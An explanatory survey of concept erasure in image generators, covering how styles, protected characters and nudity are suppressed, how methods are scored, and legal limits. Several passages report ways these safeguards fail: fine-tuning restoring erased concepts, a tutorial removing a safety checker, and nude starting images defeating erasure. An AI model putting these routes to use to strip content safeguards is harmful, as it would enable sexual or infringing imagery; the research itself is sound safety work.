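# Removing artistic styles, protected characters and logos, and sexual content from image generators: one problem or several?

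## What it means to remove a concept from an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these programs on very large collections of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web. The collections include material that some people don't want reproduced, such as paintings by artists who never agreed to take part, characters and brands that belong to companies, and pornography. Concept erasure is a group of techniques, most of them published since 2023, that change an already trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen target, which may be a style, an object or a kind of content.

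Three targets will serve as examples. The first is the style of a living illustrator. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested its method on the illustrator Kelly McKernan, among others, after reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion could imitate McKernan's work. The second is a character or logo that a company protects by copyright or trademark, such as Iron Man, which *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) used. The third is nudity, which *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* erased with the same basic training procedure it used for the illustrators.

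### From noise to picture

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, whose developers published its code and weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network does). Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide Stable Diffusion into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. A denoising network generates the image in compressed form, which saves a great deal of computation, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

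Training consists of spoiling images and having the network estimate the damage. The developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it and mixes in random noise ε. The network receives the noisy version zₜ, a step number t that indicates how much noise there is, and the embedding c of the caption. Its output is an estimate of the noise, ε̂. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the squared error small on average:

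L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. After perhaps fifty steps, the decoder turns the result into an image. An illustrator's style exists in the network only as a tendency in its noise predictions. That tendency is spread over weights that the network also uses to draw everything else, so there is no separate file containing the style that could be deleted.

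In practice the program makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor α greater than 1:

ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t) + α [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t)]

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image. Several erasure methods work by reversing its sign for the target concept.

The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers. For each region of the half-finished picture, the layer computes a "query" (Q), and for each word of the prompt, a "key" (K) and a "value" (V). The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more that word's value contributes to the output for that region. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of each key and the softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. The proportions for each word of the prompt can be drawn as a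 map, and *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) includes these maps for a picture of a bear and a bird.

Cross-attention is where words such as "Iron Man" influence the image, so it is an obvious place to remove a concept, but it does not hold everything the model has learned about a subject. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, made from different prompts, and found that cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". Other layers supplied car-like features in both cases. Information about a concept also spreads beyond its own word in the prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still generated a puppy because the text encoder had already mixed information about the puppy into the rest of the prompt.

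Newer generators differ from this description. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use flow matching. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains that in flow matching the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image, whereas older models learn to reverse the adding of noise. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also process text and image together in joint attention layers, as do Qwen-Image and other recent models according to *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026). They therefore have no separate cross-attention layer to edit, although *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that the words of the prompt still correlate with identifiable attention maps in FLUX. Papers disagree about how well older erasure methods carry over to these models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) treats Gandikota and colleagues'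 method as incompatible with flow matching, while *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) includes an adapted version of it running on FLUX. Much of the evidence on erasure still comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, so it may not hold for newer ones.

### Four places to intervene

To remove a concept, a developer can change the training data, the weights or the generation process, or add a filter around the model. *AEGIS* (2026) and other recent papers divide the options in much the same way. The options differ in cost, and even more in how well they work once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can then alter it or run it without the surrounding software.

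Filtering the training data means deleting the unwanted images and training from scratch. The developers of Stable Diffusion removed explicit images this way for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through both versions. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of just under half. Users also complained that picture quality had suffered. Training still takes a lot of computation. The project behind *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) used about 1.1 million GPU-hours on newer chips, including failed runs, for models of moderate size. Because the effect of filtering is part of the weights, it remains after they are published, at least until somebody trains the model further on the missing material.

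Changing the weights of a finished model takes far less computation. This is concept erasure in the strict sense, though Kim and Qi also apply the term to interventions during generation. Some methods fine-tune the model, briefly continuing its training with a new objective. Others calculate the new weights directly from a formula. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found that erasing one concept on a single A100 GPU took about four seconds with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which uses a formula, and about 53 minutes with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues.

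An edit of this kind is part of the model's weights. Gandikota and colleagues presented this as its great advantage, arguing that even a user who has the weights cannot get around the edit. That claim now looks too strong. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased various targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each edited model on harmless images of the same general type, such as portraits of other celebrities. The target often came back, even though they had not chosen the images to restore it. The table gives the percentage of test images in which an automatic classifier still found the target, before and after the extra training. MACE, the third method listed, combines a formula with fine-tuning.

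| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

UCE's results hardly changed, though it had achieved rather little on unsafe content to begin with. "Unsafe" here covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with nudity. Nobody can simply switch off a weight edit after the model is published, but whether the edit survives the ordinary modifications that follow depends on the method and apparently also on the target.

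A lighter approach is to intervene while the image is being generated. With a negative prompt, the user or developer names something to avoid, and the program steers each noise prediction away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method from 2022, does the same for a preset list of unsafe concepts. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes both. Neither needs retraining, but *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that such guidance can use considerable resources while the model runs and needs careful tuning. Lu and colleagues point out that these safeguards work while users can reach the model only through the developer's interface, but fail once users have the code.

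The same goes for filters, which check prompts or finished images and leave the model unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a checker that turned explicit pictures black, and a tutorial soon appeared that promised to remove it in five seconds. On a hosted service, where users never touch the model, filters can provide most of the protection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports a test with prompts written to provoke violations. For one of the company's two models, its checks blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, 10.4% led to a harmless picture, and about 0.5% led to an offending image that got through. For hateful content, 87.7% led to harmless pictures and 11.9% were blocked. Filters require running extra models on every request and building a detector for each target.

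Developers combine these measures. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, describes filtering nudity out of its training data, fine-tuning models to suppress certain concepts, and releasing weights together with filters. The licences of its most capable open models require users to run these filters. The company acknowledges that it cannot recall every copy of a published model. It expects its fine-tuned safeguards to make tampering harder, but its evaluation did not measure this.

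### What counts as gone

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two operations that people commonly call "removing" a concept. Removal, in the strict sense, takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, and the sure way to do this is to retrain without that data. Suppression makes a model or system less likely to output certain content, whether or not the model still holds the information. For example, if a photographer wants her wedding pictures out of a generator, the developer could remove them by deleting the files and training a new model on the remaining data, or suppress them by keeping the old model and blocking every prompt that contains her name.

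By this standard, concept erasure is a form of suppression, despite its name. Strict removal needs a list of items to delete, and nobody can list every image from which a model learned what nudity looks like. Even a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw him. Suppression varies in depth. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that only steers away from a concept from one that has lost the ability to produce it. A single test prompt is not enough to tell them apart. If an edited model responds to "image of a dog" with a landscape, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may only have lost the link between the word and that ability.

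Researchers usually score an erasure on three measures. If the target is "cat", efficacy is how reliably the model fails to produce a cat when prompted for one. Generality is how well the erasure extends to synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby". Retention is how well related concepts survive, such as whether the model can still draw a tiger. (Amara and colleagues call retention "sensitivity", and higher scores are better.) Improving one measure tends to worsen another. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with UCE, a classifier still recognised cats in 47% of the images that should have shown one before the edit, kittens in 73% and tigers in 90%. With Receler, a more aggressive method, the figures were 5%, 2% and 27%. No method harmed pictures of houses or hot-air balloons, so the damage falls on concepts related to the target. The usual explanation is entanglement, an overlap between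 concepts inside the model that makes erasing one damage another.

Hardly anyone will dispute which words are synonyms for "cat" and which animals are its neighbours, but for the three running examples somebody has to decide. For nudity, Amara and colleagues list "naked body" as a synonym that should go and the Venus de Milo as a neighbour that should stay. For Van Gogh, the neighbours are Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard, and the "synonym" is a description that contains no name: a sunflower field with swirling brushstrokes and vibrant, unblended colours. A method therefore scores better on generality if it stops the model from following that description. This is a sensible goal if the aim is to make the style unobtainable, but a strange one if the aim is only to stop people from typing a particular painter's name. The choice between these aims matters much more when the painter is alive and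 other painters work in a similar manner.

The question is whether removing a living illustrator's style, a protected character or nudity is the same task with a different word typed in, or whether success means something different for each. On the one-problem view, an improvement for one target is an improvement for all. On the separate-problems view, the tasks share a tool, but each has its own standard for what must be removed and what must be kept. On the middle view, the method is the same, but each target needs its own specification and its own test.

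## The case for treating removal as one problem

Naming a painter's style, a parachute or a naked body in a prompt affects the generated picture in the same way, by shifting the network's noise prediction. The argument for treating removal as one problem is that if a developer can reverse that shift for one name, the same procedure should work for any other.

Gandikota and colleagues put the idea into practice in 2023 with ESD, a method that "only requires the name of the concept to be removed". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced UCE, made the broader claim of "a unified algorithm" for erasing potentially copyrighted content, moderating offensive content and reducing gender and racial bias, all "using only text descriptions". On this view, copyright and indecency are different reasons to make the same kind of edit.

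### From a name to an edit

ESD begins with a description of the model that the developer would like to have. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates image x, and let P(c | x) be the probability that image x shows the concept c. The edited model should generate images with a probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model generates two images equally often, and one shows the concept with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With η = 1, the new weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the first image makes up 10% of the output. With η = 3, its share falls to about 0.14%.

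A diffusion model doesn't calculate such probabilities directly. Its noise predictions correspond to the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change makes an image more likely. The next step is therefore to rewrite the formula in terms of gradients. Bayes' rule gives P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η [log P(x | c) + log P(c) − log P(x)] + constant

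Neither P(c) nor the constant depends on the image, so both disappear from the gradient:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

At any given noise level, each gradient is the corresponding noise prediction multiplied by the same negative factor (a result known as Tweedie's formula). The factor cancels, which leaves the rule that ESD uses for training:

ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c) ← ε̂(zₜ, t) − η [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t)]

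The term in brackets is the concept's direction, which is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of this difference to the prediction without a prompt, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it. The rule is the same whether c stands for an illustrator, a church or nudity.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one adjustable. The adjustable copy generates a half-finished picture from the concept's name, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without. Training combines these two predictions into a target and moves the adjustable copy's own prediction towards it. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept. They didn't need a collection of images, because the training material came from what the original model had already learned about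 the concept.

One update is easy to follow for a single one of the thousands of numbers that make up a noise prediction. Say the frozen copy predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with the name "Kelly McKernan". The concept's direction is then 0.30, and with η = 1 the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. The adjustable copy starts out identical to the frozen one, so it predicts 0.50 and its squared error is 0.60² = 0.36. The slope of that error is 2 × 0.60 = 1.20. If the update acted directly on the prediction with a step size of 0.1, the prediction would fall by 0.12, to 0.38, and further updates would bring it close to −0.10. (In reality the update changes the network's weights, in much smaller steps.)

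The effect on the finished picture is larger, because generation multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt by a guidance factor, typically 7.5. The original model would use 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45 at this position. If the prediction without a prompt has stayed at 0.20, the edited model uses 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.30 = −2.05. McKernan's name now moves the picture away from McKernan's style as strongly as it used to move it towards that style.

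The formula at the start of the derivation describes a model that produces fewer images of the concept whatever the prompt, but the training only corrects predictions for prompts that contain the concept's name. How far the effect spreads depends on which weights the developer adjusts, and Gandikota and colleagues chose different layers for artists' names than for nudity and objects. They did find that erasing a phrase also affects prompts that use other words for the same thing. They erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. It appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited ones.

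### The three original experiments

Gandikota and colleagues tested the removal of artistic style on four living or recent artists, including McKernan, and on the Japanese series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They showed 13 raters five genuine works by an artist and one other image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Imitations from the unedited model scored 3.21 on average. After erasure the score was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for a negative prompt.

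Genuine works by the artist scored only 3.85, and genuine works by a similar artist scored 3.16. Raters therefore found the unedited model's imitations, at 3.21, about as convincing as the similar artist's work. The pictures made after erasure scored 1.12, so raters thought they looked much less like the work of McKernan and the others than a similar artist's work did. ESD had done more than shift the model to a similar artist's style. Pictures in the style of an artist whom ESD had not erased averaged 2.92, a modest drop from 3.21. The study was small, but the fall from 3.21 to 1.12 is many times larger than its margins of error.

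To remove nudity, the researchers trained the model on the single word "nudity" and reran the 4,703 benchmark prompts. The number of images with exposed body parts fell 83%, from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417. Many of the prompts don't mention nudity, so the edit must have affected more than the model's response to one word.

For objects, the researchers made ten edited models, each with one class of object erased, such as "church", "parachute" or "golf ball". They generated 500 images of every class with every model and counted how many an image classifier recognised. On average, the share recognised fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. Results varied widely by class. Erasing French horns reduced their share from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also reduced the share for the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches reduced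 their share only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings.

A stronger setting erases more of the target but also does more damage to other images. Gandikota and colleagues measured the damage by erasing nudity at three values of the setting, η, and checking how well a classifier could recognise ordinary objects in the model's pictures.

| η | Nudity erased | Reduction in accuracy on ordinary objects |
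|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes another nine percentage points of nudity but makes the damage almost five times as large. The researchers conclude that the best value depends on the application. This is a significant concession from the founders of the one-problem view, because someone has to decide how much damage to accept for each target.

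### The three-task test becomes standard

Style, nudity and objects soon became the usual test for a new erasure method. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their extension of UCE on all three in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The details have hardly changed since. *HyperErase* (2026) tests erasure on the same 4,703 prompts for nudity, ten object classes with 500 images each, and the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso. Its "gold baseline" is ESD, a method from three years earlier, applied to one concept at a time. *AEGIS* gives ESD's rule as the general form of the target that a model learns during erasure.

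Researchers have also run the test on newer kinds of generator. *EraseAnything++* adapts ESD's rule to the flow-matching model FLUX by replacing noise predictions with velocities, and adds terms that protect other concepts. On FLUX.1 [dev], it reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a nudity detector from 605 to 182. UCE reduced the number slightly further, to 173, but markedly worsened image quality. In a style test with 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep, *EraseAnything++* had the widest gap between the two groups. *EraseAnything++* also repeated ESD's ten-object experiment on a video generator. After the edit, a classifier recognised the erased object in about 6% of frames, and accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.4% to 76.5%.

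Autoregressive generators build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model writes text. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) tested erasure on such a model with nudity, churches and Van Gogh, and *SACE* (2026) used the same three targets on the model Infinity. Its method reduced the share of images with recognisable churches from 97% to 65%, while ESD, UCE and a third older method left it between 88% and 98%. In earlier tests on Stable Diffusion, churches were the hardest objects for ESD to erase.

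Some papers vary the usual test concepts. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the object with a celebrity, Taylor Swift. *Obliviate* (2026) covers nudity, gore and branded imagery on three autoregressive models. The branded imagery matters because the usual test contains no protected characters or logos. Its objects are churches, parachutes and tench (a fish), which nobody has a legal reason to erase. Researchers use them in place of characters such as Iron Man, assuming that a character is one more kind of object. Similarly, Van Gogh has largely replaced the living illustrators in the original study. These tests mostly use targets that a ready-made classifier can recognise, so the evidence for a shared method is strongest for concepts that few people need to remove.

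### Methods that do well on all three

If removal is one problem, a good method should do well on all three tasks, and a few recent methods nearly lead on all of them. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports that its method removed every detectable trace of the chosen art styles and of explicitly requested nudity. For six individual objects or characters, the method also had the best scores for turning the target into its replacement and for preserving other concepts.

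The clearest example from 2026 is *FlowErase-RL*, which uses reinforcement learning on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated images more likely. An image scores well if it matches the same prompt with the target left out. Attempts to produce nudity succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the next best of the three rival methods. For objects, the figures were 0.8% and 3.8%, and FlowErase-RL preserved 98.1% of the other objects. For artistic style, it tied with ESD. A rival had better image quality on the style and object tasks.

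Even here the treatment is not quite uniform. The scoring program has a dedicated detector for nudity but none for objects or artists. The researchers also found that their basic score damaged the model's other abilities when they used it for objects and styles, so they added a second score for unrelated prompts. A supporter of the one-problem view can fairly reply that these are components of a single training procedure, but a developer with a new target would still have to find out which components it needs.

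Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, made the procedure even more uniform. Their method, CeFlune, reuses ESD's reversed direction but chooses the layers automatically. It records how active each layer is with the target's name as the prompt and with an empty prompt, then edits the layers where the two patterns of activity don't correlate. The researchers compared it with 15 other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector did not find the target, for six of the models. The figures for objects are averages over churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. The last column measures how well images generated from ordinary prompts match those prompts.

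| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Objects | Match to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.75 |
| UCE | 79.0 | 43.5 | 72.4 | 25.65 |
| ESD | 68.5 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 24.99 |
| STEREO | 87.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 24.74 |
| CeFlune | 94.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 24.57 |
| SAeUron | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.07 |

SAeUron scores highest on every target because, as the researchers ran it, it more or less broke the model. When they used it to erase Van Gogh's style, five unrelated objects, including apples and dogs, also disappeared from the images. Erasure scores therefore mean little without a measure of what the model can still draw. CeFlune and STEREO are better evidence that removal is one problem, since both score above 87% on all three kinds of target with a moderate loss of other content. CeFlune also averaged 96.8% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93.2% on FLUX, but only about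 75% on Stable Diffusion XL.

These results mostly come from the people who built the winning method, and competitors who test the same method often get worse results. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method beats its rivals at removing nudity, styles and objects from FLUX.1 [dev], using the same settings for all three. *FlowErase-RL* tested that method on FLUX.1 Schnell and found that it erased objects well but preserved only 19.4% of the objects it should have kept. Li and colleagues adapted the *EraseAnything++* method to Stable Diffusion 3 and found that it left nudity in 9% of images and garbage trucks in 71%. Both tests involved a change of model, so they don't refute the original results, but they suggest that success on all three tasks depends partly on tuning.

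A developer may also want to remove several targets from the same model. When Li and colleagues erased nudity, Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes together, the average score was 83.9%, down from 96.2% when each was erased separately. The score for nudity dropped to 65% and the score for churches to 67%. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) instead trains a separate model for each target, then teaches a single copy of FLUX to imitate them all.

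### The practical arguments

Supporters of a single method also say that it would make a developer's work easier, partly because there would be only one tool to maintain. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* asserts this when it calls the ability to "seamlessly unify debiasing, erasure, and moderation" an important tool. Researchers have instead tested how long individual edits take. Li and colleagues erased parachutes with 14 methods, including their own, and the times ranged from 1.4 seconds, for UCE, to more than 53 hours. Published timings can be optimistic. Gong and colleagues say their method takes three seconds, but it took Li and colleagues 34 minutes, even though the UCE edit on which it builds was almost instant on the same type of hardware. With the fastest methods, running one tool for every target would plainly take little computing time. These timings don't settle whether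 it would take less than, say, using ESD for styles and a good filter for nudity.

Another advantage is that developers could add new targets by name. UCE shows most clearly how this would work. As Gong and colleagues set it out, the method looks for a new version W of the matrices that turn the prompt's words into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W_old‖²

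Here cᵢ is the embedding of a target such as "nudity", and cᵢ* is the embedding of its replacement, which may be empty text. The second sum preserves the response to other chosen concepts cⱼ, and the last term discourages large changes. The λs set the weight of each. The problem has an exact solution, so it requires no training. Erasing another artist only adds a term to the first sum, so UCE can edit hundreds of concepts in one pass.

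Gandikota and colleagues tested their claim about names by supplying only a name in their main experiments. Later methods often need more. *FlowErase-RL* trains on pairs of prompts with and without the target, and for nudity a language model writes the pairs. Xiang and colleagues supply pairs of images that show what the model should produce instead. For Van Gogh the replacement is a realistic picture of the same scene, for Taylor Swift it is an invented face, and for nudity it is the same person with clothes on. They report that nudity returned in at most 0.1% of attempts under seven kinds of attack. But the user of their method must decide what should replace the target, which a name alone doesn't specify.

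Treating removal as one problem could also make scores comparable. If everyone used the same prompts and detectors, a buyer or regulator could easily compare methods. This works well within a single paper, as the table above shows, but badly between papers. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Gong and colleagues counted 646 exposed body parts from the same model with the same prompts. More than half of those 646 (342) were feet, bellies and armpits, which most people would not call nudity. Xiang and colleagues found that the usual detector often flagged harmless images, and replaced it with a different one. Style scores also vary because Li and colleagues count a picture as a Van Gogh if his name is among a classifier's ten best guesses, whereas Xiang and colleagues look only at the first guess. ESD fails on 10%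 of pictures by the first measure and 2% by the second, though the prompts also differed. A shared test would require agreement on such details, which is compatible with treating removal as one problem.

For companies that publish their models, the most important argument is that the protection is built into the weights and so stays with the model after others download it. Gandikota and colleagues asserted this but did not test it, since their experiments included no further training of the edited model. Suriyakumar and colleagues later found that fine-tuning can undo an erasure, as did *Erased but Recoverable* (2026). Some all-purpose methods also lack this advantage because they don't change the weights. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which perhaps has the best claim to treating all targets alike, instead corrects the picture during generation.

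## The case for treating the problems as separate

Every method described so far makes an unwanted picture less likely, and the tests count how often it still appears. Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that this count often measures the wrong thing. Their paper is the fullest statement of the separate-problems view. It covers "machine unlearning", the research field that includes concept erasure, for both text and images. They conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what a generator produces.

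### Two goals under one name

Research on machine unlearning first focused on data protection. Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Researchers asked whether a developer could remove one person's data from a trained model without paying to train a new one. At the time, the models were mostly classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers such as "dog" or "cat". Image generators can produce an unlimited variety of pictures, and people began to expect unlearning to prevent some of those pictures as well as remove data.

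Bogen and colleagues regard removal and suppression as different goals because they address different complaints. Someone who never agreed to the use of her holiday photographs still has a complaint about the training even if the generator never draws her. A film studio may not care about any particular file and only want the generator to stop drawing its superhero.

The two goals also call for different techniques. The paper calls a photograph in a training set observed information, and a developer who finds the file can delete it. But much of what a model learns is latent information, meaning patterns across many files. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats forgetting particular training images as a separate problem. Its method reduced copying of memorised images for almost 90% of the prompts tested on Stable Diffusion.

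This distinction gives the separate-problems view only limited support. Bogen and colleagues class both artistic styles and Spiderman as "higher-order concepts", which only suppression can target, and nudity plainly belongs in that class too. The distinction therefore separates a request to delete particular pictures from all three running examples, but it doesn't separate an illustrator's style, Iron Man and nudity from one another. The argument for separating those three has to rely on where the boundaries of each target lie and what the law requires to be done about it.

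### Five mismatches

The paper lists five mismatches between what people hope to achieve by unlearning and what the techniques do.

Suppressing outputs is no substitute for removing training data. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION, a list of links to pictures on the web. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the LAION datasets were no longer public because they contained CSAM. Even if a developer erased nudity from a model so thoroughly that no detector found any, it would still have been trained on the illegal images. Suppressed concepts also tend to survive inside the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most left the unwanted class encoded in the middle layers and only masked it at the output.

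Removing training data does not guarantee that the output disappears. Suppose a developer retrains a generator without the official pictures of Spiderman so that it can't draw him. The generator could still learn what he looks like from photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. The developer could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human figure. That might work, but it would ruin the generator. Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning, yet the result depends on a fairly arbitrary decision about which pictures to delete.

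A model's outputs also depend on the information the user supplies. Many generators can start from an existing picture instead of pure noise. *ForceForget* (2026) gave edited models a nude picture as the starting point and found that most existing methods had removal rates below 30%, compared with 96.4% for its own. Some of the edited models produced nudity even from a harmless starting picture. A test that uses only written prompts would miss these failures.

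Whether an image is illegal or harmful can also depend on how it is used, and the generator has no access to that information. Somebody who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be liable for infringement, but selling the same picture on T-shirts could well be illegal. Similarly, an ordinary portrait of a real person, which no nudity filter would stop, can be used to illustrate a false news story.

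The last mismatch is in collateral damage. To stop a generator from drawing a mouse that looks too much like Mickey, a developer may have to suppress other cartoon mice. Suppressing Spider-Man may affect other superheroes with similar colours, as well as lawful parodies of him.

Better technology can narrow some of these gaps but not others. ForceForget's result with nude starting pictures, and the 98.1% of other objects that FlowErase-RL preserved, suggest that technology can reduce evasion and collateral damage. Bogen and colleagues thought it unlikely that technical solutions would improve much in the near future, and they seem to have been too pessimistic about these two problems. But no improvement in erasure can change which images a developer used for training, or what a customer does with a finished picture.

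### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

The paper's main evidence about images comes from CommonCanvas, a family of generators that Gokaslan and colleagues trained as an alternative to Stable Diffusion 2. They collected Flickr pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, and left out those whose licences forbid adaptations. That gave them about 70 million images, compared with roughly two billion in the LAION collection used for Stable Diffusion 2. Fewer than a third of the Flickr images came with any text, so they used a program called BLIP-2 to write captions.

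The collection contained personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears, for instance from visits to Disney World, but no unlicensed copies of Disney's own pictures of him. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas generated a recognisable Mickey. Bogen and colleagues think such images could count as substantially similar to Disney's character, the test US courts use to decide whether one work copies the protected expression of another. A visitor who photographs Mickey can license her photograph but not the character in it. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, later obtained pictures of SpongeBob from a larger CommonCanvas model.

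The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls the difficulty of keeping characters out of image generators the "Snoopy problem". Users can easily get the generator Midjourney to draw Snoopy, but struggle to make it reproduce a specific painting by Salvador Dalí. Sag's explanation is that a character has the same few distinctive traits in every picture, and the model learns these traits, which copyright also protects. The traits also appear in costumes, toys and balloons, so a generator can learn them even if its training data includes no frames from Disney films.

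The case shows that sorting pictures by licence doesn't exclude Mickey Mouse from a training set. Because he was in the training set, it doesn't show that a generator can produce a character it has never seen. CommonCanvas also relied partly on web data, since both BLIP-2 and the text encoder had learned from LAION data. Some of the connection between the name "Mickey Mouse" and his appearance may have come from there.

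Leaving the data out did have an effect. When Gokaslan and colleagues asked for Elsa from *Frozen* and for *The Lion King* by name, Stable Diffusion 2 drew recognisable Disney characters and a small CommonCanvas model did not. Another CommonCanvas model, trained on more images, produced lookalikes of Elsa and Harry Potter from descriptions such as "ice princess" and "a teenage wizard with round glasses", though Stable Diffusion 2's were closer. These comparisons cover only a handful of pictures, but they are consistent with the drop in nudity, by about half, after Stable Diffusion's developers filtered out explicit images. Removing data makes an output rarer, but nobody can work out how much rarer from the list of deleted files, so a developer who cares about outputs still has to test them.

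### Copyright, privacy and safety

In copyright, the target is hard to define. Courts have no formula for substantial similarity that a program could apply. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not another, and a technique that prevents copies of one drawing of Mickey may not prevent copies of the next. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) points out that the original *Steamboat Willie* version is in the public domain, while the familiar version with gloves is not. An edit based on the name "Mickey Mouse" would suppress both. US law also permits some copying as fair use, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, neither of which is visible in the picture.

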